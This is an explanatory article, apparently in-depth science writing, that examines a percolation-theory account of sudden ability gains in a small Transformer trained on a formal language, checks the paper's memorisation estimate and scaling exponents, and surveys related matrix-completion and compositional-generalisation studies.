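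In a relative sentence, a subject does something to an object. To generate one, the program picks one of 200 verbs, then an object that can undergo the action and a subject that can perform it.

The descriptors are the hard part of the language. The program links each entity to a random 15%, or 270, of the 1,800 properties that are valid for it. The other 1,530 never appear with that entity, however long training lasts. Two entities of the same class share about 40 linked properties on average, while entities from different classes share none. A model could use this overlap to infer the classes, and from them the 85% of valid pairs missing from the data.

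### Tasks, model and measurements

The model trains on three tasks. In free generation, which makes up 80% of the training data, it starts from an empty prompt and writes a sentence. In unscrambling (10%), it receives the words of a sentence in random order and has to restore the original order. In conditional generation (10%), it receives a few words, such as *subj5* and *descriptor1496*, and has to write a valid sentence that contains them. Unscrambling is particularly interesting because Wei and colleagues had found that large language models acquire it suddenly.

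Lubana and colleagues used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A Transformer processes text in a series of blocks. In each block, attention heads determine how much weight each position gives to earlier tokens, and a small network processes the combined information. This model has two blocks with two heads each and represents every token by 128 numbers. By the usual proportions of this design, the blocks have about 400,000 parameters, and the table that represents the vocabulary has another 2.5 million.

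Each iteration uses a fresh batch of 128 sentences, so a full run of 100,000 iterations covers 12.8 million. Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts the parameters with a constant step size of 0.001, so a change in step size cannot be the cause of any sudden improvement. Most results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

Two measurements test whether generated sentences follow the regularities of the language. Grammaticality is the share of freely generated sentences that a parser accepts. A type check extracts the entities and properties from a generated sentence and tests whether the language allows them to be combined. The descriptive type check covers entities and descriptors, and the relative type check covers subjects, objects and verbs.

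Other measurements track the narrower tasks. For unscrambling, exact match counts only perfect sentences, while per-token accuracy is the share of words in the right position. For conditional generation, the score is the share of required words that appear in the output. Lubana and colleagues also record the probability the model assigns to a valid descriptor given the rest of the sentence. They compute these scores on 1,000 random sentences at a time.

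The experiment uses length as a proxy for sentence type to score descriptive and relative sentences separately in unscrambling. About 94% of sentences with at most six tokens are descriptive, and about 85% of those with seven to nine tokens are relative, so each score includes some sentences of the other type.

### Three phases of learning

The model learns grammar first and begins to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 iterations, or 12,800 sentences. Its per-token accuracy in unscrambling starts to rise at the same time, presumably because knowing the usual order of parts of speech lets it put some words in the right place. Its overall performance on unscrambling and conditional generation remains poor.

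According to the appendix, the model learns the grammar after about 1,000 iterations instead of 100. The two figures probably refer to the beginning and end of the process, since grammaticality first reaches its maximum at around 1,000 iterations, when 90–95% of the generated sentences are grammatical.

At that point the second phase begins, and accuracy on the relative type check rises suddenly from almost zero to perfect. The loss drops on all three tasks, most clearly in free generation. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly on every measure, and their losses drop again. The total loss looks smoother because it is an average. The gain in unscrambling comes mainly from relative sentences, which a model can unscramble without knowing which descriptors go with which entities.

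During this phase, the score on the descriptive type check stays slightly above the 10% that a model would get by choosing descriptors at random from ten equally large classes.

The model may learn verbs so much earlier than descriptors because the training data contain far more examples of each verb. By the printed rules, sentences contain on average about 0.67 verbs with an object and 0.67 descriptors. After 1,000 iterations, each of the 200 verbs has therefore appeared about 430 times, but each of the 18,000 descriptors only about five times.

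The third phase begins at around 10,000 iterations, when the descriptive type check leaves its plateau. It then grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of percentage points. Unscrambling and conditional generation follow the same pattern after a slight delay. Their losses also drop slightly, which is visible only on an enlarged plot. The descriptive score eventually reaches 30–35%.

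Percolation is meant to explain this phase, which is the least abrupt of the three. The relative type check jumps, but the descriptive check only bends upwards. Several measurements change at about the same time, which fits the second condition of the definition, but the first condition holds only if a sharp bend counts as a discontinuity.

The attention maps show a similar progression, but its timing is less precise. Lubana and colleagues recorded the maps every 1,000 iterations, averaging over 100 sentences with the same template, and published those from five points between the start of training and iteration 50,000. A sparse pattern, in which most of the weight goes to a few tokens, first appears at around 1,000 iterations. For relative sentences, the pattern settles after about 5,000 iterations and then only sharpens, with objects attending strongly to the verbs before them.

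In descriptive sentences, the linking verb and the descriptor give little attention weight to the subject until about 30,000 iterations, when the weight increases substantially. This increase makes sense because a model needs information about the subject to pick a valid descriptor. But the descriptive score begins to rise much earlier, at around 10,000 iterations. Either small changes in attention are enough to start the improvement, or the attention maps don't show the part of the network where it starts.

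### Could the model have memorised the pairs?

A valid descriptor is not proof of inference, since the model may simply remember the pair. Lubana and colleagues therefore estimate the highest descriptive accuracy that a model could reach by memorising alone:

accuracy = 0.1 + f · min(1, 0.25·B·t·|C| / (|E||K|·R·f))

Here f is the share of valid pairs that can appear in training (0.15), B is the number of sentences in a batch (128), t is the number of iterations and |C| is the number of classes (10). R is the number of times a pair must appear in training before the model memorizes it. The 0.25 is the paper's estimate of the share of descriptive sentences, and the 0.1 at the start is the accuracy of random guessing.

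After 10,000 iterations, the model has trained on 1.28 million sentences, of which a quarter, or 320,000, are descriptive. If memorising a pair takes four examples of it, the model can have memorised at most 80,000 pairs, or 4.9% of the 1.62 million valid pairs. Adding the 10% for guessing gives a limit of about 15%, close to the model's actual score at this stage.

The published formula has "max" where it needs "min". As printed, it would give 25% at 10,000 iterations, not the 15% that the paper states, and 59% at 100,000 iterations. The second figure is impossible for a memorising model on this account, because only 15% of the valid pairs ever appear. With the correction, the limit develops as follows:

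| Iterations | Limit if a pair must appear four times | Limit if a pair must appear twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| 10,000 | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| 15,000 | 17.4% | 24.8% |
| 20,000 | 19.9% | 25% |
| 30,400 or more | 25% | 25% |

Lubana and colleagues compare the final score of 30–35% with the limits at 10,000 iterations, which they put at 15%, or 20% at best. Because the model keeps training after that point and could keep memorising, the fair comparison is with 25%, which reduces the margin from 15–20 percentage points to 5–10.

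The margin does not depend on how fast the model memorises. The estimate that a quarter of sentences are descriptive is probably too low, since the grammar produces an average of two thirds of a descriptor per sentence. Using that figure raises the limit to 23% at 10,000 iterations and 25% at 11,400, but the limit cannot rise further because the model has by then memorised every pair in the data.

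The comparison has a more basic problem. The formula suits a test of whether the model has learned pairs drawn at random from all the valid ones, but in the descriptive type check the model chooses both the entity and the descriptor. A model that had memorised the 270 descriptors linked to each entity could pass every check by using only those, without inferring anything.

Even if a pair must appear four times in training before the model memorises it, the model would have memorised about a dozen descriptors per entity after 10,000 iterations, and could build valid sentences from those alone. A score of 30–35% on this test is therefore compatible with memorisation, so the argument from the formula does not establish that the model generalises.

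The limit does apply to another measurement in the appendix, which checks whether a valid descriptor is among the 1,800 to which the model assigns the highest probability for an entity. A model that had memorized every training pair but learned nothing about the classes would score about 22%. A score well above that would be good evidence of inference, but Lubana and colleagues use this measurement only to study when the transition happens.

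### Sentences that break the rules

A set of likelihood tests in the appendix provides better evidence. Lubana and colleagues measured how probable the model considers four kinds of sentence:

- valid sentences with pairs of the kind that appear in training
- valid sentences with pairs drawn evenly from all the valid ones, most of which never appear in training
- grammatical sentences with words that do not belong together
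- sentences with the right words in a random order

While the model is learning the grammar, all three kinds of grammatical sentence become more probable. Later, the two valid kinds suddenly become even more probable, and at the same point the sentences with mismatched words become much less probable. Sentences in random order are improbable for most of training and suddenly become even less probable late in the run.

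Among valid pairs, familiar ones score only very slightly better than those drawn from the whole class. If the model had memorised 270 descriptors for each entity and assigned them equal probability, its loss would be 5.6 on a familiar descriptor but very high on the rest of the class. If it had learned only the class, it would spread the probability over 1,800 descriptors, and its loss would be 7.5 whether or not the pair was familiar. The small gap is much closer to what a model that had learned only the class would produce.

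A model that had learned nothing about descriptors would also show no gap, with a loss of 9.8 on every pair. The sentences with mismatched words are meant to rule this out, and they partly do, because the model clearly learns to reject them. But the description of the test does not separate wrong verbs from wrong descriptors. Some of the rejection, perhaps most of it, could come from the constraints on verbs that the model learns in the second phase. Separate results for descriptors would show whether the model learns to reject wrong descriptors.

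The tests and the rise in the descriptive score together still make generalisation the more likely explanation. A model that relied mainly on memory should have treated familiar and unfamiliar pairs very differently by the end of training. Lubana and colleagues also found that the model's own sentences had the same range of lengths and grammatical structures as those of the language, so the model did not get its scores by writing only the simplest sentences.

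### Other versions of the language

Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,800 entities instead of 900, and again with two classes instead of ten. In each setting, they varied the number of properties between 14,800 and 38,800. The models still learned grammar first, then relative constraints, then descriptive ones. Runs with different seeds also differed little in the base setting.

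The phases are harder to see with two classes. One likely reason is that random guessing then already gives 50% on the descriptive type check, which leaves less room for visible improvement.

Lubana and colleagues tested conditional generation less than the other tasks because evaluating it extends a run from about 12 hours to four days, probably because the model writes very long sentences to fit in all the required words. They repeated this evaluation only once, with 27,600 properties, and found the same pattern. Some other runs crashed because of computing cluster problems, and the paper omits them or reports them only up to the crash.

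### A small model and an artificial language

The experiment shows that sudden improvements can occur in a system whose rules are completely known, with ordinary training and no change in the kind of data. Knowing the rules also lets researchers test the model on pairs that were certainly absent from its training data. With a large language model, it is difficult to be sure that an apparently new combination did not appear somewhere in the training text.

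The experiment uses the same small Transformer in every setting, and only the amount of data grows during a run. But many of the best-known sudden abilities, such as three-digit addition in GPT-3, appeared in comparisons between models of different sizes. A percolation model based on data has no obvious explanation for why a larger model succeeds where a smaller one fails on the same text, and this experiment cannot provide one.

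Model size could also affect the result. With 128 numbers per word, the model may have trouble storing an arbitrary list of 270 descriptors for each of 900 entities. Learning that all the entities in a class share the same 1,800 descriptors is much simpler. A wider model might store the lists more easily and might generalise later or less.

With two blocks, the model also has little capacity to follow a long chain of facts while choosing a word. It seems more plausible that training gradually gives similar internal representations to entities that share descriptors. The model would then treat *lawyer* like *man* without tracing a path between them. Percolation could still describe when the data contain enough links for this to happen, but the experiment does not show how the network uses those links.

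Ordinary language also has many descriptors that apply to more than one class, and its odd sentences, like the one about a walking telephone, link classes that should stay separate. The clean runs don't show how many such links the training data can contain before a model confuses the classes.

Three runs per setting are also too few to show how much the timing depends on chance. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the emergence of abilities in a language model depends heavily on its random starting values. Averaging the runs can hide such differences, because sharp jumps at different times can look like one gradual rise.

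Lubana and colleagues describe their goal as "primarily demonstrative". They suggest next looking for the regularities behind sudden abilities in Pythia, a family of openly available language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They would begin with abilities that, like the one in their experiment, require a model to learn facts and combine them in new ways.

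## Does percolation predict when the ability appears?

Many processes could produce a late rise in the descriptive score, so the rise alone is weak evidence for percolation. The theory also predicts the timing, with the number of iterations needed proportional to √(|E||K|). Lubana and colleagues tested this by changing the number of properties while keeping the number of entities at 900.

They trained models on 16 languages, with 14,800 to 38,800 properties in steps of 1,600. The grammar and the 200 verbs stayed the same, so they served as a control. If adding properties simply slowed all learning, the models would also learn the grammar and verbs later.

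### Making the curves collapse

The usual way to find an exponent is to locate the transition on each learning curve and plot its position against |K|. Lubana and colleagues found it hard to define a transition point that a fitting program could locate, so they mostly used curve collapse instead. They divided the iteration count on every curve by |K| raised to some power and checked whether the curves then overlapped. If the transition point grows as that power of |K|, all the curves turn upwards at the same place on the rescaled axis.

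Suppose, for example, that the transition comes at iteration 10,000 in the language with 18,000 properties, and that its timing follows the square-root rule exactly in the other languages.

| Properties | Transition (iterations) | Divided by the square root of the number of properties | Divided by the number of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,800 | 9,070 | 74.5 | 0.61 |
| 18,000 | 10,000 | 74.5 | 0.56 |
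| 38,800 | 14,680 | 74.5 | 0.38 |

Only the correct power gives the same value for all three languages.

Dividing by √|K| collapses only the later rise in each curve. The descriptive score also has a small early rise, which comes at around 1,000 iterations in every language, so the division misaligns these early rises. No single power of |K| aligns both rises, which suggests that they have different causes.

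Sometimes the vertical axis needs rescaling as well. The order parameter in percolation is the share of nodes in the largest cluster. Lubana and colleagues had no easy way to measure this inside a network, so they used substitutes, whose values can depend on |K| for reasons unrelated to when the ability appears. One substitute is the average probability that the model gives to a valid descriptor. With ten classes, a model that had learned its class perfectly and spread its probability evenly over the valid descriptors would give each one a probability of 1/1,480 in the smallest language and 1/3,880 in the largest. The curve for the largest language would be 2.6 times lower, although both models had learned equally well. Multiplying each curve by its |K| removes the difference.

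Even a perfect measurement of percolation would need some vertical adjustment, because the giant-component equations depend on the ratio of properties to entities as well as on the distance from the threshold. At 1.5 times the threshold number of links, paths join about 20% of the pairs in a class with 1,480 properties, but only 14% in a class with 3,880.

This second adjustment makes the test less decisive. On logarithmic axes, dividing by a power of |K| shifts a curve sideways or downwards. For a straight sloping line, the two shifts are interchangeable, so many combinations of exponents make the lines overlap. A curve's horizontal position can be determined only if the curve bends. According to the appendix, the descriptive score climbs in a nearly straight line on these axes after its plateau, so nearly all the information about timing comes from the bend where the plateau ends.

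For the average probability in free generation, Lubana and colleagues accepted any exponent between 0.5 and 1.0 as a possible best fit when the vertical axis was rescaled. When they plotted the same curves without vertical rescaling, they judged that the transition points line up better at 0.5.

### The measured exponents

Lubana and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,800 entities and with two classes. An exponent of 0 in the table means the transition does not move as |K| changes.

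| Task and measurement | Base setting | 1,800 entities | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation: grammaticality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free generation: relative type check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free generation: descriptive type check | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: rank of a valid descriptor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: average probability of a valid descriptor | 0.5–1.0, probably near 0.5 | 0.5–1.0, probably near 0.5 | 0.5–1.0, probably near 0.5 |
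| Free generation: likelihood of valid sentences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of a valid descriptor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: average probability of a valid descriptor | 1.5 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: likelihood of the correct sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The rank entries cover two measurements. One is a valid descriptor's position in the model's order of preference, divided by |K|. The other is how often that descriptor ranks in the top |K|/|C|, which is the number of properties in a class. For both, the points where the curves bend overlap only approximately.

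The theory correctly predicted an exponent of 0.5 for descriptive constraints and no shift for relative ones. The lack of a shift is easy to predict, since the extra descriptors don't affect verbs or word order, but it does rule out a general slowdown. The exponent of 0.5 is more impressive because it appears in all three settings.

Unscrambling does not follow the square-root rule. Lubana and colleagues expected it to improve after percolation, because a model that knows which descriptors go with which entities would have fewer candidates for the next word. But with an exponent of 1.5, the transition comes 4.2 times as late in the largest language as in the smallest, compared with 1.6 times under the square-root rule. They leave this difference unexplained, but suggest that the model also has to learn a mechanism for unscrambling, whose difficulty depends on the complexity of the language.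 Limiting the number of inference steps cannot explain the exponent of 1.5, because that calculation gives exponents between 1/2 and 1.

A second method confirms that the unscrambling exponent is large. Accuracy on descriptive sentences stays flat and then climbs steadily when plotted against the logarithm of iterations, so Lubana and colleagues fit each curve with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The breakpoints grow as |K| to the power 1.4.

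Unscrambling these sentences may not require percolation. Under the printed grammar, a sentence with one subject and one descriptor has only one correct word order, so a model could restore it from parts of speech alone, without knowing whether the descriptor suits the subject. The model would still need to learn that each of the |K| descriptors is a descriptor. Each one appears less often as |K| grows, so this would give an exponent of about 1, which is also too small.

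It is also unclear why the exponent for |K| rises from 1.5 to 2.0 with more entities. If the transition time were a power of |E| multiplied by a power of |K|, doubling |E| would delay the transition by the same factor in every language and leave the exponent for |K| unchanged. Either the timing follows a more complicated rule, or the method cannot reliably distinguish 1.5 from 2.0.

The rank measurements offer some support for the idea that the model learns which descriptors belong to a class before it learns to use them to unscramble. In the same task, the bend in the rank curves scales with an exponent of 0.5, while accuracy scales with an exponent of 1.5.

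### How precisely the test measures an exponent

The largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over this range, different exponents predict fairly similar delays:

| Exponent | Possible explanation | Delay between smallest and largest language |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Chains of any length | 1.6 times |
| 2/3 | One inference step | 1.9 times |
| 1 | Memorising a fixed share of the pairs | 2.6 times |

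On a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 100,000 iterations, delays by factors of 1.6 and 1.9 differ by about 1.4% of the axis's length. That difference is hard to see when the curves bend gradually.

By a rough calculation, if all 16 languages gave usable transition points with independent errors of 10%, a fitted exponent would have a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is 0.17, so even this precision would barely separate them. With errors of 20%, the standard error would double, and only 1/2 and 1 could still be told apart. Lubana and colleagues judged the exponent of 0.5 from the overlap of the curves and give no error estimate for it. They obtained an exponent of 1.4 by fitting, but the theory does not predict that exponent.

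The test therefore gives good evidence that descriptive learning slows as |K| grows, and that it slows much less than unscrambling does. It also makes pure memorisation unlikely. But it can't show whether the model follows chains of any length or makes only a single inference step. Power laws in timing also aren't unique to percolation. Zucchet, D’Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that the time a network takes to learn where to attend follows power laws in the structure of the task.

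### The giant component forms too early

Percolation theory predicts where the transition should occur, as well as the exponent that describes how it moves. Lubana and colleagues tested only the proportionality given by that exponent and called the result "a strong qualitative match". The calculation here uses their published settings to find the predicted position.

The paper estimates that a quarter of the 128 sentences in a batch are descriptive, so the model trains on about 32 entity-descriptor pairs per iteration. The threshold for all ten classes is about 4,025 links, so the giant components should form near iteration 126 (4,025/32). The third phase starts near iteration 10,000, about 80 times later. If the printed grammar is right and sentences contain two thirds of a descriptor on average, the threshold comes even earlier, near iteration 47.

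By iteration 10,000, the training data have included 320,000 descriptive sentences. Allowing for repeats, these contain about 178,000 different pairs, which is 73% of the pairs that can appear in training and 44 times the number needed for percolation. Each property has about ten links on average by then, and practically all 18,000 properties are already in the giant component of their class when the descriptive score starts to climb.

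The appendix places what may be the same change earlier. It reports that the losses for unscrambling and conditional generation change slope a second time between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on |K|, and that type checks start to improve at the same points. Even iteration 1,000 is eight times too late to match the threshold. The timings also conflict with the square-root rule, since a sevenfold delay over this range of |K| implies an exponent of about 2. That exponent matches the likelihoods in unscrambling but not the descriptive type check, so the changes in the losses and the type checks probably don't coincide as closely as the appendix suggests.

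Physicists would not necessarily reject a theory for getting the position of a phase transition wrong. The position often depends on details that a simple model leaves out, while the exponents are the same for many different systems. This defence is weaker for the percolation account because it derives the exponent by counting the links at the threshold. If the ability appears at 44 times that number of links, the theory must also explain why the delay would be proportionally the same in every language.

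### Possible reasons for the delay

One possible reason is that the model can't learn which descriptors go with an entity until it has learned grammar. But even if links start to count only at iteration 1,000, the threshold comes at about iteration 1,126, still too early by a factor of nine.

A later start could bring the predicted time closer to 10,000 iterations, but it would nearly eliminate the scaling with |K|. Collecting links takes only 114 iterations in the smallest language and 185 in the largest. Adding 1,000 iterations to both gives 1,114 and 1,185, a difference of 6%, and lowers the apparent exponent from 0.5 to about 0.06. A fixed delay of nearly 10,000 iterations would leave almost no visible dependence on |K|.

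The model may instead be able to make only one inference step, in which case it would need more links before it could reach unseen pairs. By the rough formula for short chains, one step covers 10% of the pairs after about 430 iterations and nominally all of them after about 930, ignoring repeats. The exponent would be 2/3, which the measurements cannot rule out, but the predicted time is still too early by a factor of eleven.

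The prediction is much closer if a link requires repeated examples. In their estimate of memorisation, Lubana and colleagues assume that a model needs at least four examples of a pair. If a link forms only at the fourth example, the giant component forms only once about 4,025 pairs have appeared at least four times. In the base language, 243,000 pairs can appear in training, and how often each one appears follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that a pair has appeared at least four times reaches 4,025/243,000, or 1.7%, when pairs have appeared about 0.96 times on average. This takes 233,000 descriptive sentences, or about 7,300 iterations.

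The problem is the exponent. When the average number of appearances λ is small, the chance of at least R appearances is roughly proportional to λ^R. If N sentences are spread over M possible pairs, λ is N/M, and the number of links is proportional to N^R/M^(R−1). Setting this equal to the percolation threshold, which grows as √M, gives

N ∝ M^(1 − 1/(2R))

Requiring more examples delays the transition but also moves the exponent away from 1/2:

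| Examples needed per link | Threshold in the base language (iterations) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1,470 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 7,300 | 7/8 |
| 5 | 11,100 | 9/10 |

If the model needs four examples, the predicted transition moves from about iteration 6,200 in the smallest language to about 14,000 in the largest, which is 2.3 times later. The square-root rule predicts a delay of only 1.6 times. Requiring repeated examples can therefore match the observed time of the transition or be consistent with an exponent of 1/2, but not both. If the grammar produces descriptors more often than the estimated one sentence in four, all these predicted times fall by a factor of 2.7, and the model would need even more repetitions to match the observed time.

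The exponent would be preserved if each sentence had an independent 1-in-80 chance of leaving a permanent link in the network. The threshold would then come near iteration 10,000, and the square-root rule would survive because every language would lose the same share of its links. But the only reason to choose 1 in 80 is that it matches when the ability appears. Such a process is also hard to reconcile with training, which changes the parameters a little at every iteration, so that repeated examples reinforce one another. An experimenter could test it by counting the individual pairs the model has learned just before the transition. The theory requires about 4,000, whereas a model that learns each pair from four examples would have learned about 11,000 by iteration 10,000.

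### Community detection has the same exponent

A learner might also discover the classes by community detection, without following chains of facts. It would group entities whose descriptors overlap and then accept any descriptor from the group. Florescu and Perkins (2015), in *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, worked out how many links community detection requires in a bipartite graph.

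Their model has n₁ nodes on one side and n₂ on the other, where n₂ ≥ n₁. Every node gets one of two labels at random. Two nodes with the same label are linked with probability δp, and two with different labels with probability (2 − δ)p. Here p sets the overall density of links, and δ sets how clearly the groups differ. All links stay inside a group when δ = 2, as in the formal language, while the links contain no information about the groups when δ = 1.

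The task is to recover the labels on the smaller side better than chance. Florescu and Perkins proved that no algorithm can do this if p is at or below

1/((δ − 1)² √(n₁n₂))

They also proved that an efficient algorithm succeeds just above this value when n₂ is much larger than n₁. With δ = 2, the threshold is 1/√(n₁n₂), exactly where the giant component forms. The number of links at this threshold is about p·n₁n₂, so it grows as √(n₁n₂), and the exponent for properties is again 1/2.

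In a language with clean classes, percolation and the best possible statistical method therefore make the same prediction, so even an exact measurement of 0.5 could not distinguish them. Lubana and colleagues mentioned the shared scaling in the 2024 preprint but left it out of the ICLR version.

The impossibility proof shows that, for two clean classes, even an ideal learner cannot find the groups before the giant component forms. The percolation threshold is then the earliest point at which the data contain enough information, and a real network may take much longer to extract it. Under this reading, which is consistent with the late transition, percolation is necessary for the ability, but the network's learning process determines when the ability appears.

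Some ordinary statistical methods need more links to find the groups. One is singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Florescu and Perkins showed that applying it directly to the table of links works only when p is at least of order n₁^(−2/3)·n₂^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Multiplying p by n₁n₂ shows that the number of links needed grows as n₁^(1/3)·n₂^(2/3). Below this density, the strongest patterns concentrate on a tiny share of the nodes and don't reveal the groups.

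A small change to C = DDᵀ, the table of shared properties, makes the method nearly optimal. The diagonal of C only counts each entity's links, and setting it to zero before looking for patterns brings the required number of links back to √(n₁n₂), apart from a logarithmic factor. Two methods that analyse the same overlaps can therefore have different exponents, and nobody has shown which one a small Transformer resembles.

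### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to test a wider range of |K|. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 properties would delay the ability by a factor of 10 if the exponent is 1/2, 22 if it is 2/3, and 100 if it is 1. Differences that large would be visible despite gradual bends and variation between runs. With 128 numbers per token, the largest vocabulary would need only about 13 million parameters.

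Varying the number of entities would separate explanations that agree about properties:

| Explanation | Exponent for properties | Exponent for entities | Delay if the entities double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation with chains of any length | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 times |
| Best possible community detection | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 times |
| One inference step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.59 times |
| Direct singular value decomposition | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.26 times |
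| Percolation with four examples per link | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1.83 times |
| Memorising a fixed share of the pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 times |

The row for singular value decomposition is only a rough guide, because the theorem behind it assumes that one side outnumbers the other by far more than 20 to 1. Lubana and colleagues already have runs with 900 and 1,800 entities, but report only how the transition moves with |K| within each group. Comparing the two groups at equal |K| would be an easy first test, though having only two values of |E| would again limit the precision.

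Varying the number of classes could test whether a link requires repeated examples. Percolation needs √(|E||K|) links in total, however many classes there are. If one example makes a link, the ability should therefore appear at the same iteration with two classes as with ten. If a link takes four examples, reducing ten classes to two should delay the ability from about 7,300 to about 22,700 iterations, because the same sentences are spread over five times as many possible pairs. The appendix gives a range of 1,000 to 7,000 iterations for both numbers of classes, which is too coarse to settle this.

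Adding links between classes would give percolation and community detection different thresholds. In a language with two classes, if 10% of the links cross between them, δ is 1.8 and the threshold for detecting the groups rises by a factor of 1.56. If 25% cross, it rises by a factor of 4. The giant component still forms at the original number of links, but it now contains both classes. A learner that followed every chain would start to accept descriptors from the wrong class, while one that weighed the evidence would learn the right classes later.

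Experimenters could also divide a class into two halves that share no links, train a model until it generalises within each half, and then add a single link between them. This link would immediately join the two large clusters in the graph and create paths between many pairs that had none. If the model needed many such links before it treated the halves as one class, a path alone would not be enough for it to generalise across them.

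The most direct test would measure the clusters. Researchers could record which pairs the training program has used, calculate the largest cluster at any point, and test the model separately on unseen valid pairs inside and outside it. This would reveal little at iteration 10,000 of the published runs, because almost every node is then in the largest cluster. The experiment needs a language in which the number of links stays low while training continues.

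Limiting each entity to a few descriptors would achieve this. With two descriptors per entity, a class of 90 entities has at most 180 links, well below the threshold of about 402, and cannot form a giant component however long training lasts. With ten descriptors per entity, the class has 900 links, and paths join about 38% of the possible pairs. Training could still use fresh sentences, since the other words would vary. If the ability depends on percolation, a model should eventually generalise in the ten-descriptor language, mainly to pairs inside the largest cluster, and fail in the two-descriptor language. If the model needed a hundred descriptors per entity to generalise, even after very long training, the ability would instead depend on a minimum amount of overlap between entities, far above the point where a giant component forms.

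## Connectivity tests on other tasks and in pretrained models

Experiments on other tasks provide some of the evidence missing from the formal-language experiments. For a few of these tasks, mathematicians have proved which missing answers can be deduced from the data, so researchers can compare a network's successes with a graph they fully understand.

### Filling in a matrix

Matrix completion means working out the hidden entries of a table from the visible ones. This is possible only if the table has some structure. The simplest structure is rank one, where every row is a multiple of every other row. Here is a rank-one table with five visible entries:

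| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | ? |
| Row 2 | ? | 10 | 8 |
| Row 3 | ? | ? | 12 |

In column B, row 2 is twice row 1, so the hidden entry in row 1 is 8/2 = 4. In column C, row 3 is 1.5 times row 2. These ratios also determine the remaining hidden entries. If rows and columns are nodes and visible entries are links, the value 4 comes from the route row 1–B–row 2–C, which has three links, like the route from *lawyer* to *stoic*.

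Now take five different entries from the same table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | ? |
| Row 2 | 4 | 10 | ? |
| Row 3 | ? | ? | 12 |

No route leads from row 3 to column A or B. The hidden entry in row 1 could be 4, which would make row 3 read 6, 15, 12. It could also be 1, which would make row 3 read 24, 60, 12. Both tables have rank one and match every visible entry.

*Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) gives the general rule that a rank-one matrix without zeros has a unique completion if and only if the graph of its visible entries is connected. If the graph is disconnected, the recoverable entries are those whose row and column lie in the same connected component, according to *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012). The percolation account's assumption that a missing pair can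 be inferred when a path connects its two members is therefore a theorem for rank-one matrices without zeros.

Recovering many entries takes far less data than recovering all of them. In a table with n rows and n columns, a giant component forms at about n random entries, but *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) notes that connecting the whole graph takes on the order of n log n. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 6,900 entries. With 2,000 visible entries, the giant-component equations predict that 64% of the table could be recovered.

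Connectivity also affects which solution training finds. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) studies a simple model, the product of two trainable matrices, which can fit the visible entries of a matrix in infinitely many ways. The completion that training reaches depends strongly on whether the visible entries are connected.

The Transformer experiment on this task is weaker evidence for percolation than it first appears. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer model on 7 × 7 matrices of rank two with 30% of the entries hidden at random, using 256 new matrices at each step. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then dropped suddenly. Before the drop, the model copied the visible entries and predicted 0 for the hidden ones. Afterwards it predicted the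 hidden entries accurately, and its mean squared error on them fell from 0.22 to about 0.01.

Throughout this training, 70% of the entries were visible, which makes the graph connected in more than 99% of the matrices. Rank two also requires at least two visible entries in every row and column, which about 95% of the matrices have. Since the connectivity of the data did not change, the sudden drop must come from the network learning a method. Gopalani and colleagues traced much of the drop to attention. When they forced the trained model's attention heads to weigh all positions equally, the error on hidden entries went back up to 0.22, while the error on visible ones stayed small.

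They cite the percolation paper as related work but do not use percolation to explain their own result. They point to an earlier study of addition that is closer to a percolation experiment. An addition table is a rank-two matrix, and each sum in the training data reveals one of its entries. Accuracy in that study jumped as the number of revealed entries grew, so the graph itself was changing.

### Two-step inferences between interchangeable inputs

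Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out how much data a learner needs if it generalises only by treating phrases as interchangeable when they have led to the same answers before. For example, someone who has seen "the capital of France" and "the city with the Louvre" paired with the same river and the same mayor could guess that both phrases also go with the same population.

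Their main task has three inputs. A function f₁ turns the first two into a hidden intermediate result, and a function f₂ combines this with the third to give the answer:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Both functions are random tables, so the model cannot use arithmetic or meaning. Each example contains only the three inputs and the answer.

The graph has a node for every pair (x₁, x₂). Two pairs are linked if the training data combine both with at least k of the same third inputs, and the answers always match. A new question is covered if a chain of links leads from its pair to another pair that appeared in training with the same third input. A learner that relies only on substituting linked pairs for each other can't generalise outside the covered set. Chang and colleagues called this the coverage principle in an earlier version of the paper.

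Chang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 from scratch on a language of 50 tokens. With 5,000 of the roughly 61,000 eligible questions in the training data, chains of the weakest links (k = 1) already covered every test question built from familiar steps, but the model needed stronger evidence. With 10,000 examples, it learned well-supported questions much faster than weakly supported ones and stayed at chance on questions outside the coverage. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the model went sharply from failure to complete success near 20,000 examples.

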